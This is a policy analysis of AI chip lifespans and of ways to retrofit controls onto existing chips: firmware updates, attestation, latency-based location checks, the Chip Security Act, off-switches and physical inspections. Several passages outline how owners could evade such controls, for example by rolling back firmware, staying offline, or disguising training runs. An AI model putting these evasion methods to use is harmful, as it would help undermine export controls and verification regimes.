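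GPU failures on the Titan supercomputer were spread unevenly over time and across the machine. One of the two failure types peaked at around three and a half years, and both were typical signs of a failing resistor on the circuit board. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), which covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, found that reliability depended heavily on cooling. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the study's charts as showing that, in the coolest section of the cabinets, more than 90% of the best-placed GPUs and over 60% of the worst-placed survived for six years.

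### From a failure rate to a half-life

If a constant fraction *r* of the surviving chips breaks for good each year, the fraction left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The half-life, the time until half of the chips are gone, is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − *r*), where ln is the natural logarithm. At the Llama 3 rate of 9.1%, that is −0.693 ÷ −0.095, or about 7.3 years. The table compares this with the half-lives at the two rates from Meta's newer data.

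| Chips lost each year | Half-life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 7.3 years | 62% | 39% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 77% | 60% |
| 3.2% | 21 years | 85% | 72% |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast for 2047. Fans, solder joints and capacitors wear out, so the failure rate should eventually rise. Nobody has run H100s long enough to know when, because Nvidia began shipping them only in 2022, and most AI chips are less than about a year old.

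Operators of older machines plan to use them for many years. The French supercomputer Jean Zay runs its GPUs hard for five or six years and then gives them lighter work for several more. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which estimates the environmental impact of a model trained there, therefore assumes a life of ten years. Permanent losses in the first five or six years are probably well below the 9% a year from Llama 3, because that figure includes so many faults that a reset or repair could fix. A regulator should expect most of the chips sold in 2026 to be able to run in 2031, and at least a large minority in 2036.

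### The dispute over accounting lives

Much of the public argument about how long AI chips last is about company profits. When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. A $30,000 chip costs $10,000 a year on a three-year schedule and $5,000 a year on a six-year one, so the longer schedule raises reported profits in the early years.

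Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, argued in November 2025 that Nvidia's products have a cycle of two to three years and that large technology companies were assuming much longer lives in their accounts. He called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*) and estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

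Amazon, Google and Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of their servers before the largest purchases of AI chips. Amazon went from three years to four in 2020, and all three companies had settled on six by 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Among smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, CoreWeave assumes six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, and told investors it did so because technology was changing faster, especially in AI.

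SiliconANGLE defends chip lifespans of around five years by arguing that chips move to easier work as they age. They spend a year or two training leading models, then answer users' requests, and finally handle jobs that can wait. Nvidia makes a similar argument and points to the second-hand market.

The technology lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar replies in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that this market is too small to absorb so many chips at good prices. By December 2025, the rent for an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10, and an A100, from the previous generation, rented for $1.35. Kshirsagar concludes that rents barely covered running costs. But electricity was only a small part of those costs. An H100 and its share of a data centre's other equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 11 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

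Kshirsagar's argument about scarce power is more convincing. A data centre that cannot get more electricity can earn more by using its supply to run newer chips, which do more work per watt. It may then replace older chips that would still make a profit somewhere with spare power.

Events in 2026 have favoured the longer estimates. The head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said in February that AWS had never retired an A100 server, more than five years after Nvidia launched the chip. A co-founder of CoreWeave reported strong demand "all the way back to the Ampere generation", which includes the A100, according to PC Gamer's *CoreWeave co-founder says even older GPUs are still rising in price*. Both companies sell access to old chips, and Goedecke points out that AWS might have been replacing broken A100s with unused spares. But Google also says it runs seven- or eight-year-old TPUs at full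 capacity.

The popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" is poorly sourced. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous investor's social media post, which quoted an unnamed Google engineer, probably from a paid interview.

Who owns the chips matters more to a regulator than their book value. If the companies are right, most of their chips may stay with a few large, easily found owners for five or six years. If Burry and Kshirsagar are right, those owners will sell much sooner, and large numbers of working chips will reach unfamiliar buyers at low prices. The shorter lifespan estimates are therefore more worrying for anyone trying to control the existing stock.

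### PCs and ordinary servers

About 1.5 billion PCs are in use and 250–300 million are sold each year, which implies that the average PC stays in use for roughly five or six years. The same calculation for servers of all kinds gives about six years, but the figures are uncertain enough that the true average could be anywhere from three to ten.

Many machines last much longer than the average. Windows 11 officially requires a security chip and a processor from about 2018 or later, so most PCs that can't run it were already at least seven years old when Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025. The analyst firm Canalys had estimated their number at about 240 million, and a Dell executive put it at 500 million. Web traffic that month suggested that around 40% of Windows PCs still ran Windows 10, including many that could have upgraded for free.

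Microsoft offered security updates for those PCs for another year to consumers and for up to three years to businesses. The PCs still work without them, but are at greater risk from hackers. Owners can also install Linux, a free operating system. Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 7 in January 2020, and about 3% of Windows PCs were still using it four years later.

Gaming cards can last just as long, partly because most of them are idle for much of the day. Nvidia's GTX 1060, launched in 2016, still appeared in Steam's hardware survey nine years later. A card that old has too little memory to be much use for large models, but the powerful cards sold in 2026 may still be running in the mid-2030s.

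### What a ban would do to service lives

All of these lifespans come from a period when owners could easily buy something better. A ban on new uncontrolled chips would make the old ones scarcer, so owners would treat fewer failures as permanent. They have little reason to pay a technician to fix a V100 that sells for $60, but they may put much more effort into repairing a chip they cannot legally replace.

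Repair shops in China already fix Nvidia chips that owners cannot simply send back to Nvidia because of US export controls. By July 2025 about a dozen small companies were repairing banned Nvidia chips, mainly H100s and A100s, according to a Reuters investigation carried by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One handled up to 500 chips a month and had a test room with 256 servers, while another repaired about 200 a month for around 10% of the original price, according to The Decoder's summary, *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. Repair shops also take working components from circuit boards they cannot repair, according to GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025).

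Repair can greatly extend the half-life. If 9% of chips break each year and technicians fix half of those, the permanent loss falls to 4.5% a year and the half-life doubles to about 15 years.

Five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze in 2026 (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Buyers also began to adapt gaming GPUs for AI. Few owners would scrap a server at that price, and some might keep spare chips in storage, where they hardly wear.

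Shortages of spare parts, however, would shorten the hardware's working life. Used CPUs and network cards are easy to find, and those were seven of the eight parts that Cao and colleagues had to replace. GPUs and their memory are harder to replace. If nobody may sell new ones without controls, repairers will have to take them from broken machines, and each repair will leave fewer. A regime could also forbid manufacturers to service unregistered chips. That would hurt owners who depend on the vendor, as IBM did for many of its repairs, but China's repair trade developed without Nvidia's help.

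Manufacturers could also withhold new drivers. Existing programs would keep running, but newer AI software might not, and owners would need skilled programmers to adapt it. Cao and colleagues wrote their own program to run language models efficiently on V100s.

More frequent breakdowns would slow a large training run without necessarily stopping it. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. With ordinary methods, each failure halts all the chips for about 10 minutes, so only 44% of the time goes to training. Their method raises that share to 80% by letting the healthy groups of chips continue while the affected group restarts. An owner of ageing chips could use the same technique.

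Electricity is probably the most serious constraint on anyone running old chips in secret. Matching the 16-bit arithmetic of 10,000 H100s would take about 80,000 V100s, which draw up to 300 watts each. With cooling and other equipment, the V100 site would need nearly 50 megawatts, compared with 14 for the H100s. A government might accept the higher electricity bill, but it would find the larger power connection much harder to hide.

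## Adding controls by software update

If most chips sold in 2026 can still run in 2031, waiting for them to break is a slow way to bring them under control. A software update is the cheapest alternative, because the maker writes it once and can send it to a million chips without anyone opening a server.

Software updates can add controls of varying strength. A reporting update makes the machine send information about itself, such as which chips it contains and how busy they are. A dishonest owner could falsify the report, because the software that produces it runs on the owner's computer. A verifying update adds evidence that an outsider can check, such as a signature from the chip. A disabling update makes the chip slow down or stop unless it has permission to run.

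Owners have more reason to resist the stronger controls. A cloud company may not mind sending its chips' temperatures to Nvidia, but the buyer of a smuggled H100 would try hard to avoid an update that could make a $30,000 chip useless.

### What an update needs in order to bind an owner

Four things have to be in place before an update can bind an owner who doesn't want it:

- a maker who can sign new firmware for the chip
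- a chip that accepts only signed firmware and rejects older versions
- a way to deliver the update to the machine
- a reason for the owner to install it.

Secure boot blocks firmware that lacks the maker's signature, so a regulator needs authority over the maker. The United States can give orders to Nvidia, but not to Huawei. Google both designs its TPUs and owns many of them, so outsiders can learn little from an update that Google signs for its own chips unless an independent party has examined the firmware.

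Old generations of hardware are a problem even when the maker is willing to cooperate, because engineers have to write and test new firmware for each model, including models the company no longer wants to support. A law could require Nvidia to resume work on the V100, but it couldn't compel a maker that has gone out of business.

Nvidia's GPUs have required signatures on important parts of their firmware since 2014. This stops owners from installing firmware they wrote themselves, but they can still reinstall the maker's old firmware, which has a valid signature and lacks the new control. Preventing that takes rollback protection. In a common design, the chip contains a row of tiny fuses that it can burn but never restore. An important update burns one, and the chip then rejects any firmware with a version number lower than the count of burned fuses. The fuses must be in the chip when it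 leaves the factory, so a regulator would need to know which models have them. Public documentation on this is patchy.

Rollback protection also does nothing until the new version is on the chip, so delivering the update matters as much as the cryptography. Large data centres are easy to update because their operators already manage servers remotely and update them in batches. Other sites are air-gapped, or disconnected from the internet, often for security, so somebody has to carry each update in and install it by hand. Gaming PCs are usually online, but their owners decide when to install a new driver, and most never update a graphics card's firmware.

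Owners also need a reason to accept the update. A government can threaten fines, and a chipmaker can threaten to withhold repairs, new software or the next generation of chips. These threats work on a company that expects to keep buying from Nvidia, but they are much weaker against someone who bought smuggled chips, gets them repaired in Shenzhen and could never have bought from Nvidia openly.

The second-hand V100 cluster that Cao and colleagues built combines these problems. It could run offline with its builders' own software, so the owner of a similar cluster would lose almost nothing by ignoring an update.

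### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's service for monitoring data-centre GPUs, is the closest thing to a large retrofit of AI chips. In December 2025, Nvidia presented it as an optional tool that customers would install themselves to spot overheating, wasted capacity and failing parts. A small program on each server, called an agent, collects readings and sends them to a website where the customer can see the whole fleet. The agent can read a GPU's settings but cannot change them, and anyone can inspect its source code.

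The service also offers attestation on some chips. Nvidia explains the process in *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, its guide to the finished product:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of the firmware and configuration it is running.
2. The GPU signs the measurements, using a certificate on the chip that traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
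4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it. An owner can stop the agent from sending anything, but can't produce a false pass without breaking the security of the chip or Nvidia's service. The service's features depend on the chip's generation.

| Generation | Examples | What Fleet Intelligence offers | Who vouches for the chip |
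|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's newest data-centre chips | Monitoring and attestation | The chip, by its signature |
| Blackwell | B200 | Monitoring and attestation | The chip, by its signature |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Monitoring only | Software on the owner's server |
| Earlier data-centre chips | A100, V100 | Not on the list of supported chips | Nobody |
| Consumer GPUs | Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards | Not on the list, which has only data-centre chips | Nobody |

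Hopper chips already seem to have the necessary hardware but lack the supporting service. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that researchers have used an H100's ability to prove its identity in a working demonstration of location checks. If so, Nvidia could probably extend attestation to millions of chips already in use. Doing the same for older chips would be much harder because Nvidia introduced the security features behind GPU attestation with Hopper.

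On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its optional Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia stated the requirement in a single sentence, which sets no date and does not mention the chips these companies already own.

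The choice of customers makes sense. Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips Nvidia at first could not find, is a neocloud. Neoclouds also depend on getting the next generation of chips before their competitors do, so Nvidia has far more influence over them than over an anonymous buyer in a Shenzhen market.

Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement. Huang put Hopper sales outside China at 4 million by late 2025. If every GPU in the programme were a Hopper, it would cover about 2.5% of those chips, and Nvidia has since sold several million newer ones.

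Epoch AI measures the world's stock of chips in H100-equivalents. If all 100,000 chips were Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would total about 250,000. Based on a rough extrapolation from Epoch's growth rate, the world's stock in autumn 2026 was around 40 million, so the programme would cover about 0.6% of it. The true figure depends on the mix of chip generations, which Nvidia did not give.

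Coverage will grow, and Nvidia could raise it quickly by extending the requirement to more customers. The way the service establishes location is a weakness that is harder to fix. Nvidia's guide describes locations as groups of machines that the customer has enrolled together, so the service would not catch a customer who moved some servers but left them in the same group. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites to check.

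### Location verification

Checking a chip's location without trusting its owner takes a physical measurement. GPS is a poor choice, since its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. The usual proposal is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message. It works like this for a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia:

1. A trusted organisation sets up a landmark, a server at a known place, in Kuala Lumpur.
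2. The landmark sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
4. The landmark checks the signature, which proves which chip has answered, and notes how long the reply took.
5. It works out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled in that time.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so if a reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres away. A chip that replies to Kuala Lumpur in 2 milliseconds is therefore within 300 kilometres of the city. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 17 milliseconds.

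An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply. But because no signal can travel faster than light, the owner cannot make the chip seem nearer as long as its secret key stays secret. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested, and no reply may mean that the power is out, the chip is broken or the chip has been shipped to China.

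The estimate is more precise when the landmark is close. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from an advocacy group that supports compulsory checks, gives a precision of about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. A single landmark can guarantee that precision only if the reply arrives within about half a millisecond. Signals in optical fibre travel at two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight, so the landmark would have to be well within 80 kilometres of the data centre.

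The equipment is cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that the system would need 100–500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and the whole system could be ready in as little as six months. The H100 demonstration used servers rented from Google's cloud, so some landmarks may not need new hardware. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that a software-only version seems feasible in the near future, and suggests combining it with a central register of chips.

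Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a later, more cautious assessment, *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen), in September 2026. It compares methods by whether outsiders can verify the result, how accurate and secure it is, and whether inspectors can repeat it. Timed messages and physical inspections do best. Timed messages are more robust than other ways of locating a device, inventory software, and inspections by video or post. They also cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grows.

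CSET expects location verification to help enforce export controls by producing leads for investigators and raising smugglers' costs, at a price it calls "feasible but non-trivial". It also thinks the method has significant shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention. Among other things, it recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, because a chip may change hands several times and a later owner may not report anything. It also recommends that an independent operator run the landmarks, since a chipmaker that ran them would be checking up on its own customers.

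For existing chips, the timing of the update matters most. If a chip gets the update while its legitimate buyer still has it and later disappears, its replies will stop, and investigators will have an address and a date to start from. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, so even this would be an improvement. A chip that reached China in 2024 will probably never get the update, because its owner would have to install it.

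Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale, because they are inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. That claim is hard to accept for periodic checks, given CSET's findings and the H100 demonstration. The article argues more convincingly that a chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Knowing the location can still help enforce an export control, but it would help much less with a ban on large training runs, since a prohibited run can take place in a building where the chips are allowed to be.

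### The Chip Security Act

The bill closest to making such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), by July 2026 the Senate planned to include it in a package of changes to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026, and that the text of the defence bill was expected within days. The details here come from the June 2026 version of the Act, and the final version may differ.

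Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to report on which mechanisms it plans to use, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to put them into force. Chips exported after that would need a mechanism for checking whether someone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be a timed message, a periodic inspection or a statement from a US company that all its chips are accounted for. If Commerce accepted such statements from the big US cloud companies, those companies could comply abroad without updating any chips.

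The bill would lead to software updates for few of the chips already abroad, because it would require a mechanism only for those that move to another country or change hands abroad.

The bill would also steer Commerce towards lighter controls. One clause says the bill does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that limits a chip by location, or a location check that needs hardware changes. That clause does not forbid the department from requiring them, and a neighbouring clause leaves its other enforcement powers unchanged, so the CAIS Action Fund overstates when it describes the bill as explicitly forbidding kill switches.

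Rehman, a blogger without legal training, raises some practical objections in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Inspections would be "periodic", which could let an owner hide chips before inspectors arrive. The deadline for the basic mechanisms is now a year, up from 180 days in the 2025 bill. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and then two more to require them. Commerce would not have to keep a record of chips' locations, although Rehman thinks one could later help verify a treaty.

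The June text is also weaker in one respect than the version a House committee passed in March. Under the March version, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but under the June text it only "may include" one. Without that duty, the government might never learn that a chip had stopped responding.

Chipmakers have opposed the bill mainly on technical grounds. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade associations asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full feasibility study before any law was passed. They pointed out that many data centres are air-gapped and cannot answer messages from outside. The bill addresses this by allowing inspections and company statements instead. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially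 infeasible".

Nvidia belongs to the association, but its staff seem to have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, has designed computer chips and supports the bill. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

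Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but Nvidia's conduct makes it more plausible. Less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would require some customers to use a tool that verifies identity and location. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

The industry also worries that foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to an American company or government, and that some may turn to Huawei. This concern is harder to dismiss than those about feasibility. Supporters reply that reliable checks would let the United States approve more exports to countries where smuggling is a risk. Which effect is larger depends on how good the alternatives to Nvidia's chips are. The bill would let Commerce waive the requirements if foreign competition made them too damaging.

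### Firmware off-switches

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. Reuters reported in 2025 that he was planning a bill to stop chips from starting up unless they had the proper export licence. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under that bill, an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect.

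On existing chips, such a licence would have to work through firmware. The maker would issue a signed update that checks for a valid licence when the chip starts and perhaps at intervals afterwards. The licence would be a short file, signed by the licensing authority, containing the chip's identity and an expiry date. Because an update cannot add circuits, the check would have to run on the chip's existing security processor. It would be easier to defeat than the thousands of separate blocks in the *Embedded Off-Switches* design for new chips.

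An off-switch based on an expiring licence is the only kind of update that still restricts a chip after its owner takes it offline. A chip whose licence expires every month stops working within a month of being disconnected, whereas a chip that only reports its location stops reporting but keeps working. However, someone has to install the update first, and an owner who learns that one is coming has a strong reason to disconnect early and keep the old firmware.

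The authority also has to decide what happens when the licensing system breaks down. If chips keep running without a renewal, an owner can escape the control by staying offline. If they stop, an ordinary fault could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Long licences and grace periods reduce this danger but give evaders more time. A six-month licence would give someone with 10,000 H100s more than enough time for several training runs above MIRI's proposed limit.

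Nvidia argued against kill switches in August 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the company about the security of its chips. It said that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and should not have them. It argued that a built-in way to shut down a chip is a permanent weakness because hackers and hostile governments can look for ways to use it, and that customers would lose confidence in American technology. Nvidia accepted software that the user controls, such as tools for monitoring a fleet of GPUs, but objected to mechanisms that work without the user's knowledge or consent.

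Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips to foreign customers who share that distaste, but the security argument is sound. Anyone who stole the licensing key could issue licences to the people the regime was meant to stop, and anyone who took over the system could switch off chips around the world. That risk is hard to justify for catching smugglers, since location checks would provide many of the same leads, but easier to justify for someone who believes, as MIRI does, that an uncontrolled training run could lead to human extinction.

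### Two earlier attempts by makers

Chipmakers and device makers have tried before to restrict what customers do with their hardware. In April 2010 Sony released an update that removed owners' ability to install Linux on older PlayStation 3 models and use them as ordinary computers. Sony said it did this for security reasons.

Sony let owners refuse the update and keep Linux, but those who did could no longer play online, and new games and films might not work. For most people that was reason enough to accept it. The US Air Force, which was building a supercomputer from more than 1,700 of the consoles, did not need online games and kept the old firmware. Its main difficulty was replacing consoles that broke, since newer ones did not support Linux.

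The restriction also failed to stop determined users, who could restore Linux after hackers broke the console's protections within a year. Customers who had paid for the feature and then lost it brought a class action, which Sony eventually settled for $3.75 million. That is a small sum for Sony, but a government that disabled data-centre chips would face claims from owners who had paid $30,000 for each one.

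Sony's experience suggests that a company can get ordinary owners to accept a control by making it a condition of access to a service, and that those who give up the service instead often have a serious use for the hardware. Samsung could go further in 2016 because phones are nearly always connected to a network. It used an update to stop recalled phones from charging.

Nvidia's attempt was more cautious. In 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them. In February, Nvidia responded with the RTX 3060, a new card meant to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Nvidia applied the limit only to newly made cards and said it would not reduce the performance of cards it had already sold.

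The limit on the first card failed within weeks. Nvidia introduced an improved version that May, again only for new cards, and within about a year miners could run those at full speed too. Nvidia had designed the limit into its own products, with signed firmware and a driver to support it, and the customers it targeted were motivated only by a modest profit.

A limit on AI training in gaming cards would probably be harder to maintain than one on Ethereum mining, which was a single well-known calculation that hardly changed from day to day. Training a neural network uses much the same arithmetic as running one, and games increasingly use small neural networks to improve their graphics. A limit that reliably detected training would probably slow some games too, giving the owners of well over 100 million cards a reason to avoid the update.

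## Modifying servers or moving them to monitored sites

An owner can refuse a firmware update or tamper in private with a machine that has accepted one. Physical controls are harder to avoid if inspectors can enter the building. The inspectors can monitor the machine, add hardware to it, or have it moved to a site they already monitor.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspections can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet. Their report for MIRI is about how rival governments could check each other's AI work, so it assumes an opponent who has physical access to the chips and might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

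### Cameras, power meters and cables

The easiest physical control is to list the chips in a building and make sure they stay there. Inspectors can do this without taking servers apart. They point cameras at the racks, check what passes through the doors and seal each server so that opening it visibly breaks the seal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already works this way, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

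Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved or opened a machine, but not what it is computing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, though they doubt that anyone could do this to a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

Power meters give a rough idea of how much computation the chips are doing, again without opening the server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could use them. The operator would declare every job its chips have run. Inspectors would repeat small parts of those jobs on a separate, trusted set of chips, then check whether the declared jobs add up to the amount of computation implied by the meter readings.

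The weakness is in adding up the operations, because chips often repeat some during training to save memory. A run declared as 10^25 operations may really have taken 1.5 × 10^25, so an operator could claim to have repeated operations and use the time for something else. Scher and Thiergart also expect that a state could disguise training as ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% less efficiently, a loss it could easily tolerate.

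Inspectors can restrict chips more directly by limiting the cables between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. The slow links are enough for running a finished model, because a pod only has to receive questions and send answers. Training across several pods would be very slow, because every step would have to wait for data to cross those links.

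One training step on a model with 70 billion parameters produces 140 gigabytes of changes, at two bytes per parameter. Sending them over a 1-gigabit-per-second link would take nearly 19 minutes. A pod writing 100,000 words a second for its users would use only about 0.5% of the same link.

Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective methods if governments need one soon, because it uses existing equipment and inspectors don't have to see any code. It would make some permitted work harder, especially work with images and video, and developers may find ways to train with fewer exchanges. The pods would also have to be small. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, a pod of 128 could complete 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's later draft treaty, on its own in about seven and a half months.

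A network tap copies the data passing along a cable, so inspectors can compare it with the work the operator has declared. To install one, technicians have to reroute cables but don't have to open the servers. The tap misses anything that chips inside the same server send one another, which is most of the traffic. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's capacity at about 900 gigabytes a second on its links to other chips in the server and 128 on the route to the wider network.

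The main problem with taps, which Baker and colleagues list as unsolved, is how to prove from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared job. Engineers also have to design suitable taps or find existing ones. Because the copied data could reveal valuable secrets, both sides would need a secure place to analyse it.

### Hardware inside the server

A network card connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Technicians have to open the server to replace the card, but they can do so without touching the AI chips. Modern cards have their own processors and encryption circuits, and some can read an AI chip's memory. A modified card could therefore observe more than a tap can, and could also block traffic.

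Petrie and Aarne explain how modified cards could control which servers work together:

1. The operator declares which servers need to exchange data.
2. Each card asks an outside authority for permission and receives the public keys of the approved servers.
3. Each card creates a secret key for its own traffic and sends it, encrypted, to the approved servers only.
4. The cards encrypt everything they send from then on, so no other server can read it.

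An authority could use network cards to limit the size of a cluster without learning what it is computing. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier in its data centres, which suggests the approach is practical. But large cloud companies have built their own network hardware and software around such cards, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing them would be possible but costly.

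Like taps, the cards miss traffic between chips that are linked inside a rack. Nvidia's newer racks link 72 chips this way. If each chip equals about 2.5 H100s, one rack has the computing power of about 180 H100s, and its chips can train a model together without sending the changes through a network card.

Technicians could instead replace the management module, a small board that monitors the server's condition, including its power use. On some servers the module plugs in, so swapping it is fairly easy and has little effect on the server's performance. However, the data the AI chips process does not pass through it, which makes it easier for an attacker to feed the module false readings.

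A more ambitious option is to add a separate processor, which Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor, to check the AI chip's work. Technicians would open the server and plug the processor into a spare slot. It could then take snapshots of the AI chip's memory at random moments, compare them with the declared job and repeat a small sample of the calculations. Finally, it would sign a certificate that the job had followed the rules, without revealing the model.

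The extra processor doesn't have to be nearly as fast as the AI chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so repeating the work of one of them takes about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. The connection is the weak point, because data from the AI chip's memory passes through several other components to reach the slot, and a skilled owner could alter it along the way. Nvidia's security mode for confidential data also blocks other companies' devices from reading the memory directly, so Nvidia might have to change that mode.

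### Enclosures that reveal or punish tampering

This added hardware is useless if the owner can unplug it or feed it false data. A secure enclosure around the AI chips and the processor that checks them is meant to prevent this, and it is the most difficult retrofit. The enclosure monitors only for tampering with its own structure. One design has a fine wire mesh in its walls and sensors that detect the change in the mesh's electrical properties if somebody drills through it.

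A tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs of tampering that inspectors can find later, while a tamper-responsive one immediately erases the secret keys that the chip needs to prove its identity or destroys the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that large capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip. Engineers could add these capacitors to existing machines, but a similar method using millions of tiny fuses has to be designed into the chip.

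Fitting an enclosure around an existing server would mean shutting the server down, removing it from its rack and probably rebuilding part of it. Cooling is one difficulty, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Air cooling needs openings in the enclosure, which an attacker can use, and liquid cooling needs pipes through the enclosure wall.

Repairs are another difficulty, since the enclosure should ideally stay closed once sealed. Meta reported faults in between 3.2% and 9.1% of GPUs a year. At those rates, a server with eight GPUs has a 23% to 53% chance of at least one GPU fault in a year. A reset would fix many of these faults without opening the box. For the rest, Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, so the server can keep working after a few failures.

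The main weakness is that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, Petrie and Aarne think. They found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard for cryptographic hardware, all made by IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but somebody did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne don't know what an attack would cost per device. If the cost were high enough, a state might open a few enclosures but not 10,000.

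### How long a retrofit would take

Published estimates for adding secure hardware range from one year to nearly eight. The table includes new chips because they are the alternative to a retrofit.

| Work | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Add a secure processor and enclosure to existing machines | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart, in their discussion of what to start early |
| Build the full version of that design, for old or new chips | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart, in their list of mechanisms |
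| Make more secure chips until they are most of the stock | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Build the hardware into new chips until older ones no longer matter at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

Petrie and Aarne get their range by adding two estimates. They guess that chipmakers would need one to four years to change their designs, and they use Epoch AI's data to estimate that a new generation of chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the previous one useless for leading-edge work.

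Scher and Thiergart's figures are less well supported. They call their feasibility estimates quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. They also assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. With that much support, they expect the time needed to depend mostly on research and engineering. Someone must also find the chips before they can be retrofitted.

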